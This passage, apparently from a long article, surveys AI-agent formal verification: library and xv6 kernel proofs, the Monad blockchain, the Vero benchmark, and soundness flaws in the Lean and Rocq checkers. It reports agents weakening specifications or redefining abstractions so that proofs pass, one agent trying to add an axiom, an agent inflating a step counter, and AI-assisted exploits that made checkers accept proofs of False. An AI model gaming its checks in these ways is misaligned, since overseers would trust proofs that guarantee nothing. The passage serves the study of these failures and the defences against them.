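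A program can also end normally and still give a wrong answer. An interpreter that prints 5 for 2 + 2 would satisfy a "never crashes" specification. The project used a stricter specification for the zlib code in the Linux kernel. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that this code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. The project also produced an interpreter, written in Rust, for a subset of Python and checked it with Verus.

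### One sequence of calls

A harness usually calls a library in one fixed way, and this limits the theorems more than the choice of processor does. Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, made up a small library to demonstrate the problem. It has three functions, which open a stream of bytes, read from it and close it. The read function works like this:

```
read(len):
    if pos >= size: return 0
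    if len > size: len := size
    copy len bytes, starting at pos
    pos := pos + len
```

The third line is wrong because it limits the request to the size of the whole stream instead of what is left, size − pos. The harness opens a stream, requests 64 bytes once and closes the stream. When it makes the request, pos is 0, so the two limits are equal. The harness never crashes on any input, and a proof of this would be valid.

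Programs normally use such a function to read the stream in pieces, and this gives a different result. If the stream has 64 bytes and the program asks for 40 bytes twice, the second read starts at byte 40 and copies 40 more. Only 24 are left, so it copies 16 bytes from beyond the end of the stream.

Lim and colleagues measured how much of each real library the theorems involve by counting the public functions that each harness calls. The share called averaged 22.1% across 29 of the libraries. It was 58% for the compression library zlib, 6.5% for the JSON parser cJSON, and 0.7% for the web cache Varnish.

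These percentages partly overstate the gap, because a single call to a parser can run thousands of lines inside the library, and developers tend to write harnesses for the functions that handle untrusted data. They also partly understate it, because a harness that calls every function may still call them in only one order.

Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which interprets its input as a list of instructions. In their example, one byte determines whether to open, read or close, and the next sets the length. The harness skips calls that the library's documentation forbids, such as reading a closed stream, since a crash after such a call would be the caller's fault. Agents wrote these harnesses for the 29 libraries, and people reviewed them. The harnesses call 89.3% of the public functions on average, and fuzzing with them found new bugs.

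So far, crash-freedom for any sequence of calls is only a challenge for others to prove, and it will be harder to prove than for one fixed sequence. A fixed sequence starts from a fresh library and makes a few known calls, but to cover any sequence, the agent needs an invariant that holds between calls, whatever the program did before. In the stream example the invariant is pos ≤ size. The faulty limit breaks it, because two 40-byte reads leave pos at 80 in a 64-byte stream.

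Even the new harness doesn't cover every legal use. The example keeps only one stream open at a time, and the stream is never longer than 255 bytes because one byte sets its length. It would miss a bug that occurs only with a stream of tens of megabytes.

### Which proofs outsiders can check

Anthropic and Theorem have published proofs for 32 of the 123 libraries, including zlib, OpenSSL and Mbed TLS. Anyone with the files and enough computing time can check these proofs in Rocq. Lim and colleagues studied what the theorems cover for libraries chosen from this release, but they don't report rechecking the proofs. For the other 91 libraries, the evidence is the companies' own account. Both companies have a commercial interest in the result, since Anthropic sells Claude and Theorem sells verification.

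Outsiders can confirm the bugs more easily than the proofs. A maintainer can confirm a crash by running the library on the reported input. Confirming that no input crashes the library requires the theorem, the formal models behind it and the whole proof.

Google DeepMind chose a more demanding specification, which people helped write. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report proofs about the machine code of libsignal, which encrypts messages in the Signal app. The theorems include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't use them to read earlier messages. A library could leak every message without crashing, so no ordinary fuzz test would check this property. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean and didn't change the library. To accept the proofs, a reader has to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor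 rules.

### A blockchain that must not run out of fees

Category Labs works on the Monad blockchain and writes its own specifications. A blockchain is a ledger kept by many computers that agree on the order of transactions, and users pay a fee for each transaction. In an experience report, Category Labs describes bugs it found through formal verification, including several that language models had missed in ordinary reviews.

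To save time, Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before carrying them out. When they accept a transaction from Alice, they have only her balance from three blocks earlier. If she has spent the money since then, she can't pay the fee. As of June 2026, the software would stop processing the block in that case, halting the chain.

Monad reserves up to 10 units of its currency, MON, in each account for fees. With some exceptions, it cancels any transaction that would use the reserve for something else. Category Labs wanted to prove fee solvency, the property that every accepted transaction can pay its fee when its turn comes. The proof, which covers a formal model of the design, took four person-weeks in July 2025. People wrote it by hand because AI agents weren't yet good enough.

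The attempt exposed a bug in the design before anybody had written the code. The design checked only the reserve of the account that sent a transaction. But Alice can authorise a program to act for her account, and Bob can send a transaction that calls this program and makes it transfer all her money. Bob's reserve is untouched, so the check passes, but Alice can't pay for her next transaction. The corrected design checks every account whose balance changed, except accounts that are programs.

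Monad's developers had proved its design correct, but had not yet proved that the C++ code matched it, when a bug crashed one computer on its test network. Monad runs transactions in parallel by guessing their starting balances, and repeats a transaction if a guess that matters turns out to be wrong. One group of programmers changed how the software records which balances matter, while another group, unaware of the change, was writing the reserve check. As a result, the check could use an out-of-date balance without the software detecting it. The developers fixed the bug long before the public launch. According to Category Labs, the proof that the code matched the design, which the developers completed later, would have exposed the bug.

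In 2026, the company gave language models the old designs and code to see whether they would find the bugs.

| Bug | Ordinary review | With a formal specification or proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The design checked only the sender's reserve. | Claude Opus 4.8 missed it. | People found it while writing the proof. |
| A delayed increase in a user's reserve let unpayable transactions through. | Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed it. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.8 found it. | Opus 4.6 found it while attempting a proof, and Gemini by reading an older proof. |
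| The C++ code used an out-of-date balance. | Opus 4.8 missed it in repeated trials. | Opus 4.8 found it when asked for a counterexample to the specification. |
| The C++ code read past the end of one array into the next. | Opus 4.8 missed it, although the prompt asked for this kind of error. | The proof of the C++ code exposed it. |

In the third case, Opus 4.8 was first given the specification and asked for a proof sketch, and it produced a false one. It found the bug only when asked for a counterexample in the next prompt. Category Labs has seen this often. Agents can spend days trying to prove a false statement, then find a counterexample immediately when asked for one. The company now writes the specification first, asks for counterexamples, repairs the design and repeats these steps before trying any proof.

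The bug in the last row is specific to source code. A function processed two adjacent 32-byte arrays as one 64-byte block by reading past the end of the first array into the second. The C++ standard doesn't allow a program to reach one array through a pointer into another, even when the arrays are next to each other in memory, and compilers rely on that rule when they optimise.

Category Labs wrote a short program to show what can happen. It stores 123 at the start of the second array, then loops one place past the end of the first array, overwriting the 123 with 0. When they compiled it with GCC 15 at a high optimisation level, the function returned 123 although the memory contained 0. The compiler gave no warning and kept the old value because it assumed that the loop could not touch the second array.

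A proof about machine code, like those of Anthropic and Theorem, would succeed for such a function whenever the compiler happened to produce the intended instructions. The proof would be valid, but the next version of the compiler might produce different instructions. Category Labs proves the C++ itself, using BRiCk, a framework that translates the source into Rocq and provides a separation logic for reasoning about it. This rules out the error for every compiler that follows the standard, but the reader has to trust the compiler and the translation.

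The trials are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Category Labs says that its sample is too small for firm conclusions, and that newer language models may have seen its earlier proofs in training. It also chose bugs that its own verification work had found or would have found, so the trials can't show how many errors a review would catch and a proof would miss. Opus 4.8 did catch some such errors. It found a different and perhaps subtler bug in the first design, which people had also found, and an error in a C++ function that nobody had proved. Stronger language models have come out since. To its credit, the company published many of the chat logs and described a crash that its own proof had not prevented.

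Fee solvency isn't yet proved for the running system. The proof assumes seven properties of the part of Monad that executes transactions. It covers the C++ code that checks reserves, but not the Rust code that decides which transactions to accept. Category Labs has also proved that running a block's transactions in parallel gives the same result as running them in order, but only for a simplified version of the code that omits all changes since February 2025.

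### Finding bugs and proving their absence

Formalising a program is a good way to find bugs even if nobody finishes the proof. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents copy functions from the standard Python interpreter into Lean, line by line. The agents tested each copy against real Python and then proved theorems about it. This led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. The copies that passed review cover 16% of the interpreter and its libraries, so most of Python has no theorems proved about it.

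Tolmach and Klaus make the same distinction about a case in which Opus 5.5 formalised part of Anthropic's software and produced 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They write that the bugs were real, but that a run like that doesn't establish whether the code is correct.

Two lists of a program's bugs allow a rough estimate of how many are left, which a single list can't provide, however long it is. Category Labs describes a method that biologists use to count frogs in a pond. They catch, mark and release some frogs, then later catch some more. If the first catch has n₁ frogs, the second has n₂, and m of the second catch are marked, the pond contains about n₁ × n₂ / m frogs. Similarly, if one review of a program finds 20 bugs and another finds 15, with 5 in common, the estimate is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60 bugs, of which the reviews have found 30. The formula assumes that the reviews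 are independent, but two language models tend to find the same easy bugs, which makes m too large and the estimate too low.

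## What goes wrong when proofs become very large?

The xv6 proof has 1.6 million lines, and the library proofs together have about a hundred times as many. Nobody reads proofs of this size. Agents can write them one theorem at a time, but they often miss how the theorems depend on one another. The people in charge can also lose track of what the agents have decided.

### Whole projects instead of single theorems

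The benchmark *Vero*, from August 2026, measures whether agents can complete a whole project. It contains 43 software projects translated into Lean, 13 from verification projects in Dafny, Verus or Coq and 30 from Python. Together they have 743 functions to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. In a small banking example, one specification requires a new account to have a balance of zero. This specification involves the three functions that check whether an account exists, create it and read its balance, so a change to any of them can break the proof.

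In the proof-only mode, the agent receives finished functions and proves the specifications about them. In the code-and-proof mode, it also writes the functions and must prove the specifications about its own code. In both modes, a project counts as solved only if the agent proves every specification within 90 minutes. The creators give no partial credit because an agent could collect it on easy specifications. In the code-and-proof mode, the agent's code may also violate a specification that the agent hasn't proved.

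| Language model | Projects solved, code and proof | Projects solved, proof only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 43 | 10 of 43 |
| GPT-5.5, medium effort | 2 of 43 | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 43 | 2 of 43 |

In the code-and-proof mode, GPT-5.5 at very high effort proved 87.3% of all specifications, and the average project has 63. If its failures had been independent and equally likely for every specification, it would have completed a project of that size about once in 5,000 attempts. It completed 27 of 43 projects, so its failures must be concentrated in certain projects. Every language model failed to complete the same ten projects in both modes. One of these constructs the real numbers, and no language model proved any of its 82 specifications. Stronger language models have come out since.

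In the code-and-proof mode, a small gap can also make a whole project fail. Opus 4.8 proved 116 of the 127 specifications of a data-compression project when it was given the functions. When it had to write the functions itself, it left three blank, so the project didn't compile and scored zero.

### Missing invariants

One project is a blockchain piggy bank that people can put money into and only its owner can smash. All four configurations, in both modes, proved the same 17 of its 23 specifications and failed on the other six. Each of the 17 is about a single call, for example that inserting a negative amount fails, and an agent can prove it by going through the possible cases.

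The other six are about every state the blockchain can reach, or about a whole run. One requires that the piggy bank's recorded balance equal the money it holds on the blockchain whenever it has no outgoing actions pending. Proving this takes an inductive invariant, not just an analysis of a single call. The invariant must also cover states with pending actions, because the next step may start from one of them. The agents could prove what one call does, but not that the contract never enters an invalid state.

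GPT-5.5 did find such an argument in another project, a contract that records deposits in a tree. One specification requires that a batch of deposits gives the same result as making the deposits one at a time. Induction on the length of the batch fails at first, because the next deposit is only known to work if the state after the previous one is still valid and its settings haven't changed. The agent combined five facts into one stronger statement and proved them together, just as the invariant for the two workers needed an extra clause about the lock. In an earlier round of tests, GPT-5.5 had left seven of this project's 79 specifications unproved, all because it lacked one lemma about how the tree changes when a leaf is added. It later proved all 79, so a failure of this kind doesn't show a fixed limit on what the model can prove.

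In 80 of the 82 runs that solved a project, at least two specifications relied on the same lemma. Across all 82, lemmas the agent wrote made up more than 70% of the typical proof. *Vero* also compares specifications by the length of the lemma chain in one successful GPT-5.5 proof. In the other runs, agents proved more than 80% of the specifications that needed no extra lemma, but when the chain had four or more lemmas, they proved 51% in the code-and-proof mode and 39% in the proof-only mode.

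Agents seldom change their code when a proof gets stuck. In a project on polynomials, Opus 4.8 wrote its own version of a function that the specifications also define, and then needed a lemma that the two versions always agree. It attempted this lemma in 16 scratch files but never copied the definition from the specifications, which would have made the lemma trivial. It proved only 17 of the 48 specifications.

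Choosing code to suit the proof can produce a program that is too slow to use. In one project, the reference code assigns workers to jobs at the lowest total cost using the Hungarian algorithm, which is fast but intricate. Every language model proved 12 of the 19 specifications for that code. In the code-and-proof mode, Opus 4.8 and both versions of GPT-5.5 instead wrote a program that tries every possible assignment, and proved all 19. With 20 workers and 20 jobs there are about 2.4 quintillion assignments, so the program would never finish in practice. The proofs are still valid because the specifications set no requirement for speed.

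### Errors in the benchmark itself

If an agent can't prove that code meets a specification, the specification may be wrong. During the benchmark's preparation, *Vero* also let agents prove that the reference code violates a specification, that no code could satisfy it, or that two specifications contradict each other. This audit exposed 38 faulty specifications in nine of the 43 projects, although people had reviewed every translation. All 38 were repaired before the tests described above.

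In 18 cases, the translation into Lean had changed a definition or its meaning. In 17, a condition was missing. For example, three specifications stated that combining two rows of bits gives a row as long as the first, which is false if the second row is shorter. The direct contradiction was between two specifications for a decoder of Base64, a way of writing data as text. One treated "=" as padding, while the other required the decoder to reject a range of characters that included "=".

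The repairs also needed checking. Four specifications compared the number of ones in a row of bits with a limit, and failed when the row was so long that the count did not fit in 64 bits. The first draft of a repair was also wrong for very long rows, and a second agent caught the mistake.

Two agents audited the specifications, so capture-recapture, the method biologists use to estimate animal populations, can estimate how many were faulty. One agent found 33 faulty specifications, the other found 30, and 25 of these were the same. The estimated total is 33 × 30 / 25, or about 40. Together the agents found 38, so at least two more probably went undiscovered. This estimate leaves out specifications that are too weak, which are true and easy to prove, so an audit that looks for false or contradictory specifications can't detect them.

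### What agents did on a long project

Each test in *Vero* lasted at most 90 minutes. The xv6 project lasted 102 days, with hundreds of agent sessions building on one another's work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe several problems from it that a short test wouldn't show.

Agents made unstated assumptions about the goal or about what they were allowed to change. When one agent directed several others, nobody could review all of these assumptions, and a bad one could block a proof without anyone seeing why. The remedy was to restart often with a new agent. At a convenient point, the old agent wrote a status report, and the new one read it and explained to the researchers what remained to be done and how it would proceed. This often revealed the hidden assumption.

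Starting a new session didn't help when the assumption was already in the code. Agents wrote new specifications and proofs with little supervision, but were much worse at revising existing ones. Even for a simple reorganisation, the researchers had to prompt the agents carefully to keep them from building something that already existed or returning to the old design.

Agents also altered specifications. Early in the project, one file held a function's specification, its proof and the abstractions it used. An agent that got stuck would often change the specification to make the proof easier, or redefine an abstraction so that the specification promised less or even nothing. The researchers then split the material for each function into four files:

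- The specification file states what the function must do.
- The code file records facts about its machine instructions, mostly generated by a script.
- The proof file shows that these instructions meet the specification.
- The link file joins the proof to the proofs of the functions it calls, and fails if they rely on different specifications.

The agents could now tell which files to leave alone. The split also let Rocq check many functions at the same time.

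Some agents never converged. One had to prove the kernel safe from any user program, and began to describe all the instructions and memory contents such a program might have. Another had to add the number of the current processor core to the specifications, and started rewriting every specification and proof in the project. After watching for several days, Kaashoek and Zeldovich would stop the agent, discard its work and write a more precise goal. Three parts of the project took three attempts each. They partly blamed themselves for these failures, because they had not yet fully understood the problems they were setting.

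Asking other agents for a review worked better than asking the same agent to think again. One agent spent two days on the proofs for the kernel's disk buffers, revising its design and finding new faults in it. A second agent then read all its designs and quickly found why they couldn't work, and a third found problems that the second had missed. The three exchanged about ten drafts in a few hours, along with a Rocq outline that contained the definitions and statements but assumed the proofs. The first agent then finished the job in about two hours.

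### A crash-safety theorem that proved nothing

The most serious problem came to light near the end and concerned crash safety, which means that the file system is still consistent after a restart, no matter when the power failed. A power failure can interrupt xv6 halfway through a change to its files, so the kernel first writes each group of changes to a log and completes any logged changes when it next starts.

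The project's crash-safety theorem assumed that, at every start, the disk contained a fresh copy of the original disk image, rather than whatever was on it when the power failed. Because the original image is consistent, even a kernel that filled the disk with garbage just before a power failure would have restarted with a consistent file system in the formal model. A real disk keeps its contents, so the theorem had no bearing on recovery from a real power failure.

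The agents' notes already contained this fact, as one of many bullet points in the document on crash safety. The researchers hadn't read that document to the end because most of it was irrelevant detail. (The project now has 165,505 lines of such notes.) As the kernel proof neared completion, they asked an agent whether all current tasks were finished, expecting a yes, and told it to archive the finished documents. The agent replied that crash safety was not finished. No agent had raised the problem until one had to decide whether to archive the document.

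Rocq couldn't have detected the mistake. If the specification of an internal function is too weak, the proof of another function that relies on it usually fails. No other proof relies on a theorem at the top of the project, so a weakness there causes no failure unless somebody proves a further result from it. The later console theorem is such a result. It requires a file saved before a power failure to be there afterwards, which would be false on a machine whose disk resets at every start.

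Proving real crash safety was one of the parts that took three attempts. At first, every system call needed its own argument about what would happen if the power failed during its writes. The researchers then had the agents prove just once that the log turns a group of writes into a single change, and forbade any mention of individual writes or recovery in the layers above it.

### How long the proofs are

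The gap between seL4's 23 lines of proof per line of code and xv6's 240 depends heavily on what one counts.

| What the count includes | Lines of proof | Lines per line of kernel code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| seL4, with libraries and generated parts | 200,000 | 23 |
| xv6, everything | 1,597,440 | 240 |
| xv6, only what agents wrote | 1,266,274 | 190 |
| xv6, only the part about the kernel | 724,667 | 109 |
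| xv6, only the proofs of kernel functions | 445,970 | 67 |

The full xv6 count includes proofs about user programs and a general framework that others could use for a different kernel. The part about the kernel alone is still almost five times as long as the seL4 proof, relative to the amount of code verified. Some of the extra length comes from working with machine instructions and several cores. But the later Lean version is about half as long as the Rocq version, which suggests that much of the Rocq text was unnecessary.

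The library proofs can be compared with the xv6 proof only by lines of proof per machine instruction. OpenNET's figures of 600,000 lines for 18,000 instructions give about 33 lines per instruction, while the kernel part of the xv6 proof has 83. The library theorems are simpler because they involve a single thread and mostly rule out crashes.

### The cost of checking and repair

A long proof takes a lot of computing time mainly because computers have to check it repeatedly. The xv6 project used a machine with 96 GB of memory. A full check takes 81 minutes, including 56 for the main proofs and 17 for listing the axioms on which the final theorems depend. Agents spent a substantial part of their running time waiting for Rocq.

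Some single files also took several minutes to check, and an agent repairing the last lines had to wait for the whole file to be rechecked after every attempt. The researchers built a tool that keeps the checked part in memory and restarts from the first changed line. They also kept asking agents to make the proofs check faster. One agent examined how Rocq itself ran and found operations whose running time grew with the square of the input size, which it could avoid by using other tactics.

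Changes to the kernel's source add more work, because the proofs then need repairs. Over the 26 updates, agents changed 118,420 lines of specifications and proofs, with a median of 2,822 lines per update, and they wrote scripts to do much of this work. Adapting to a new version of the processor description took longer, at 10.9 hours of agent time, because the new version changed what had to be proved about page tables.

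Proofs that rely on an SMT solver can also break after a small edit to the code, because the solver searches for a proof afresh each time and may fail where it succeeded before. In a talk about scaling up verification, the developers of Lean recall that Z3 helped find thousands of defects at Microsoft but was too brittle for proofs about whole programs.

The same talk describes a bottleneck that arises before anyone starts on the difficult part of a proof. A tool first has to step through the program and generate proof obligations, the formulas that together imply the specification. Andres Erbsen, a verification engineer at Google, reduced the problem to a program that contains the same pair of commands n times in a row:

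```
read x
y := x
y := y + y;  y := y - x
y := y + y;  y := y - x
...
```

The specification requires y to end up equal to the number the program read. A person can see immediately that it does, because each pair of commands doubles y and then subtracts x, which leaves y equal to x again. But with Lean's standard framework for writing tactics, the time needed to prove this grows faster than the length of the program.

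After each command, the goal contains the whole remaining program and a record of the assignments so far. If the tool goes through all of this at every step, a program twice as long takes about four times as long to verify, because there are twice as many steps and each takes about twice as long. Real programs have many thousands of commands, and an agent repeats this work at every attempt.

Lean's developers built a framework, SymM, that stores repeated expressions only once and reuses earlier results. With SymM, the time for Erbsen's program grew in proportion to the program's length, up to n = 1,000. They also moved Velvet, a Dafny-like verifier written in Lean, to SymM. Velvet had been about three times slower than Dafny, but in preliminary tests after the move it was faster on 24 of 27 programs. Better language models don't make this work unnecessary, since they still have to wait for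 the checker and can't speed it up.

### Unread proofs and unread specifications

The proof kernel checks every line of a proof, but it can't determine whether the specification matches what people wanted, so somebody has to read the specification. For the xv6 console theorem, the definitions that give the statement its meaning take up 4,627 lines, not counting the description of the processor. That is about 0.3% of the project, and a careful person can read it.

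Researchers at Microsoft had a similar experience with F*, a language for writing programs together with their proofs. *Proofs Promptly*, an experience report by Ioannidis, Swamy and colleagues (2026), describes using agents to build verified data structures, translate existing code into F* and move old proofs to new frameworks. Experts described each problem in plain language, reviewed the specifications that the agents wrote and occasionally supplied a key invariant. Ioannidis and colleagues estimate that the work, which took three experts two weeks, would have taken about half a year by hand, but they call their account anecdotal.

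A larger experiment shows how much work reviewing can take. In *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents*, Swamy (2026) told an agent in one line to pick algorithms from a standard textbook, implement them and prove them correct. After about a month of occasional guidance, Claude Opus 4.6 had produced more than 100,000 lines for around 50 algorithms and data structures, none of them written by Swamy. A reviewer has to read roughly 5,000 lines of specifications and know each algorithm well enough to judge whether its specification is right.

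Many specifications weren't right at first. For example, the agent proved several versions of Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source to every other point in a network, before it had a useful specification.

| What the agent proved | What was wrong with it |
| --- | --- |
| The distance from the source to itself is at most zero. | It leaves out every other point. |
| If a certain flag is set, the distances are consistent with one another. | The program sets the flag itself, in an extra check that the algorithm doesn't need. |
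| No computed distance is greater than the true one. | A program that answers zero for every point would satisfy it. |
| Every computed distance equals the true one. | Nothing. This is the final version. |

All four proofs could pass the checker. Swamy had other agents review the specifications several times, but they missed the needless check in the second version, which Swamy then found. The proofs about running time depend on a counter that should go up by one at each step of the algorithm, but in some early versions the agent added a large number at the end instead. Swamy gave feedback about a dozen times on Dijkstra's algorithm alone, and much of the library still needs expert review.

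Swamy thinks it might have been better to settle all the specifications before letting the agents write code. Having the checker do more also reduces how much reviewers have to read. At the start of the project, the part of F* that handles programs with changeable memory didn't check that loops end, so a proved program could still run forever, and a reviewer had to look for that by hand. A colleague added the check during the project. After seeing a few examples, the agent supplied the arguments needed to show that nearly every loop in the library ends.

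## How far does the proof checker remove the need to trust the AI?

Readers of a theorem like the one about xv6 rely on the checker instead of reading the proof. Each step of the proof must follow from earlier ones by one of a fixed set of rules, and a small program can check this no matter who wrote the step. People can study that program once and then use it on every proof.

This argument removes most of what a reader would otherwise have to trust. But it depends on the checker being correct, and in 2026 people working with language models found ways to prove false statements in two of the leading proof assistants.

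### What a proof kernel does

Robin Milner worked out one way to build a checker about half a century ago. The checker has a protected data type called "theorem", and the only way to create a theorem is to call one of a few functions, each of which applies one rule of logic. One such function takes the theorems "A" and "if A then B" and returns "B". Tactics can be arbitrarily complicated, but they can create theorems only by calling these functions, so a faulty tactic may fail but can't create a false theorem. Isabelle and HOL Light, a smaller proof assistant, work this way.

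In Lean and Rocq, tactics instead build a proof object, a complete record of the argument, and the proof kernel checks that record. Proof objects take up a lot of memory, but anyone can save one to a file and give it to a different checker. The part of Lean that turns what an author types into a proof object is, as de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, puts it, untrusted by design. (Leonardo de Moura created both Lean and Z3.)

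Automated verifiers such as Dafny and Verus require trust in much more code, because they rely on Z3 to search for counterexamples to induction. If Z3 finds one, a person can substitute its values into the program and see whether the step breaks the invariant. If Z3 finds that none exists, its result normally counts as the proof, and no other program checks it. A bug in the translation into formulas, or in Z3's search or arithmetic, can then make the verifier accept a false theorem. Isabelle's Sledgehammer avoids this by using outside solvers to search for a proof, which Isabelle then rebuilds from its own rules, so a wrong answer from a solver leads only to a failed proof.

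Even a perfect proof kernel is only one part of the trusted base.

| Part of the trusted base | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Statement of the theorem | It promises too little, like xv6's first crash-safety theorem. |
| Definitions behind the statement | A term such as "consistent" means less in the proof than readers expect. |
| Axioms | One of them is false. An agent on the xv6 project tried to add an axiom to get past an obstacle. |
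| Formal models of the processor and devices | The real machine behaves differently, for example by reordering disk requests. |
| Translation of the program into the proof assistant | The proof is about a slightly different program. |
| Checker | It accepts an invalid step. |
| Computer and software that run the checker | A memory error or a faulty arithmetic library changes the answer. |

The author of the proof isn't on this list. But agents often write items that are, such as the specifications of Swamy's algorithms or the Lean copies of Python's functions, and the checker doesn't remove the need to trust those.

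### Reasoning without a checker

FM-Agent follows the structure of a proof but leaves out the checker. In *FM-AGENT*, Ding, Wang and Chen (2026) applied it to systems of 11,000 to 143,000 lines written by coding agents. FM-Agent is based on Hoare logic, which gives each piece of code a pre-condition that must hold before the code runs and a post-condition that holds afterwards. For example, if x > 0 before `y := x + 1`, then y > 1 after it. These conditions are normally formulas, but in FM-Agent they are English sentences, and a language model does the reasoning.

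The language model begins at the program's entry point and works down. It writes each function's specification mainly from what its callers expect, because a specification based on the function's own code could repeat the code's mistakes. It then works out what is true after each block of the function in turn, and flags a possible bug if the end result doesn't satisfy the post-condition.

One of the bugs was in a C compiler that Anthropic had generated with Claude Code. To save time, a function that recognises C keywords first rejects any word that doesn't begin with one of 16 permitted characters. The list omits the first letter of `nullptr`, which became a keyword in the 2023 C standard. The specification that Claude Code derived from the function itself included the same restriction, so the code satisfied it. The code failed the specification derived from the callers, which required the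 function to recognise all C keywords up to the 2023 standard. FM-Agent then wrote a short C program containing `nullptr` that triggered the bug.

FM-Agent checked each system within two days and found 522 new bugs, although the developers had already tested the code in several ways. It reports a bug only after a test has triggered it, so developers don't have to trust the reasoning behind a report. But if it reports nothing, they have only the language model's judgement that the code is right. In a preliminary trial, Claude Code predicted the output of short functions correctly in 438 of 444 cases, or 98.6%. If each inference were right that often and errors were independent, a chain of 50 inferences would be free of errors only about half the time. FM-Agent also can't handle concurrent code, which contained several of the bugs that the xv6 proof found.

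### Proofs of falsehood

People attack a proof assistant by trying to make it prove False, a statement that has no proof in any consistent logic. Since any statement follows from False, someone who can prove False can also prove that any program is safe.

In March 2026, people searching with Claude found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, the proof assistant that the xv6 and library projects used. The best-documented case came from Lean. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Extensive testing had found no exception. Lean accepted Kumar's disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

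The disproof was invalid. According to de Moura, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False and reported it on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Lean's kernel did not check one part of certain data types that contain other data types. nanoda checked that part but, because of an unrelated flaw, did not check a name in another kind of expression. Kumar's proof was built so that the expression Lean never checked was one that nanoda wrongly accepted.

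Jeremy Chen had already reported the flaw in nanoda. The checker's developers had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, but the copy that accepted the disproof was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, although he can't rule out that the language model had seen Chen's report. Lean's release notes for July 28, 2026, advised anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update both checkers.

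That summer, Lean's developers fixed at least seven other flaws that could let Lean accept a false theorem. Patrick Hulin found the first with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes for July 22, 2026. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's AI systems to find or demonstrate most of the others. The rest of the table comes from Lean's release notes for August 10 and August 21, 2026.

| Release with the fix | Flaw | Further check that stops it |
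| --- | --- | --- |
| July 22 | The kernel accepted some definitions that mentioned undeclared variables. | rechecking in a separate process |
| August 10 | A user's names could clash with names the kernel uses internally. | rechecking in a separate process |
| August 10 | The kernel handled Lean's module system incorrectly. | rechecking in a separate process |
| August 10 | The kernel didn't recognise every way of describing a proposition. | nanoda |
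| August 21 | The result of a comparison could depend on which comparisons came before it. | nanoda |
| August 21 | The kernel misjudged whether certain expressions were propositions. | probably lean4lean, another checker. nanoda accepted the false proof. |
| August 21 | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory. | any checker that doesn't use Lean's runtime |

The August 21 release also required a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in old versions could make Lean's results wrong. *Who watches the watchers*, on kirancodes.me, describes a night of automated testing in which Claude found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime.

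Kumar's exploit used Lean's features for generating Lean code to send a malformed definition straight to the kernel. If someone types the same definition as ordinary source text, Lean reports an error before the kernel sees it. Some people therefore proposed restricting those features. De Moura rejects the idea because an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process.

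A kernel flaw doesn't make existing theorems false. Once someone has found and fixed the flaw, users can run the old proofs through the repaired kernel, and any proof that depended on the flaw will fail.

### Auditing the axioms

Lean's official guide to validating proofs distinguishes honest authors, who may make mistakes, from malicious ones, who try to mislead the checker. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the malicious category. The blue check marks in the editor are enough for everyday work by honest authors, but unreviewed AI proofs need further checks.

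A quick test is to have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on. Most Lean mathematics uses only three standard ones. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows why the list matters. Using GPT-5.6, the security company had found an extreme case in which Lean's logical definition of a text function disagreed with the compiled version. Its "proof" used a feature that runs compiled code and accepts the result as fact. The company derived a contradiction from the two conflicting answers, then used it to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and the editor showed the usual check marks.

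The problem was visible in the axiom list, which included a fourth axiom that amounted to trusting the compiler. The proof kernel had worked correctly, because the author had chosen to accept that axiom. Lean's developers merged a fix for the associated memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

Axiom lists can also change for harmless reasons. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that depends on two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in 4.36.0. Its meaning is the same in both, but the newer release proves a small fact the theorem needs in a different way, using another of the standard axioms. An audit should therefore compare the list with the axioms the reader accepts, not with the previous list.

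### Rechecking against a fixed statement

Opening a Lean file can run any code the author has put in it. That code can interfere with the kernel in memory, or change Lean's syntax so that a line that looks like a familiar theorem means something else. Reading the source or watching the editor is therefore not enough to confirm that the theorem has been proved.

A tool called comparator addresses this by separating the claim from the proof:

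1. Someone the reader trusts writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement but no proof. A Lean configuration file names the theorem and lists the permitted axioms.
2. The AI's solution runs in a sandbox that limits what its code can do to the rest of the computer.
3. Lean exports the resulting definitions and proof objects to a text file that contains no executable code.
4. In a fresh process, comparator checks that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge and uses only the permitted axioms, and the kernel checks the proof objects again. The user can have nanoda check them too.

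This stops an author who weakens the statement, adds an axiom or tampers with the running kernel, but not a proof object that exploits a flaw in the kernel's own rules. The export file carries that object into the clean process unchanged, so Comparator alone could not have caught Kumar's proof.

Anthropic combined these checks for its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in August 2026. The proof has 29,511 theorems and 13 million lines, and uses only the three standard axioms. Both comparator and nanoda accepted it.

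### When two checkers fail together

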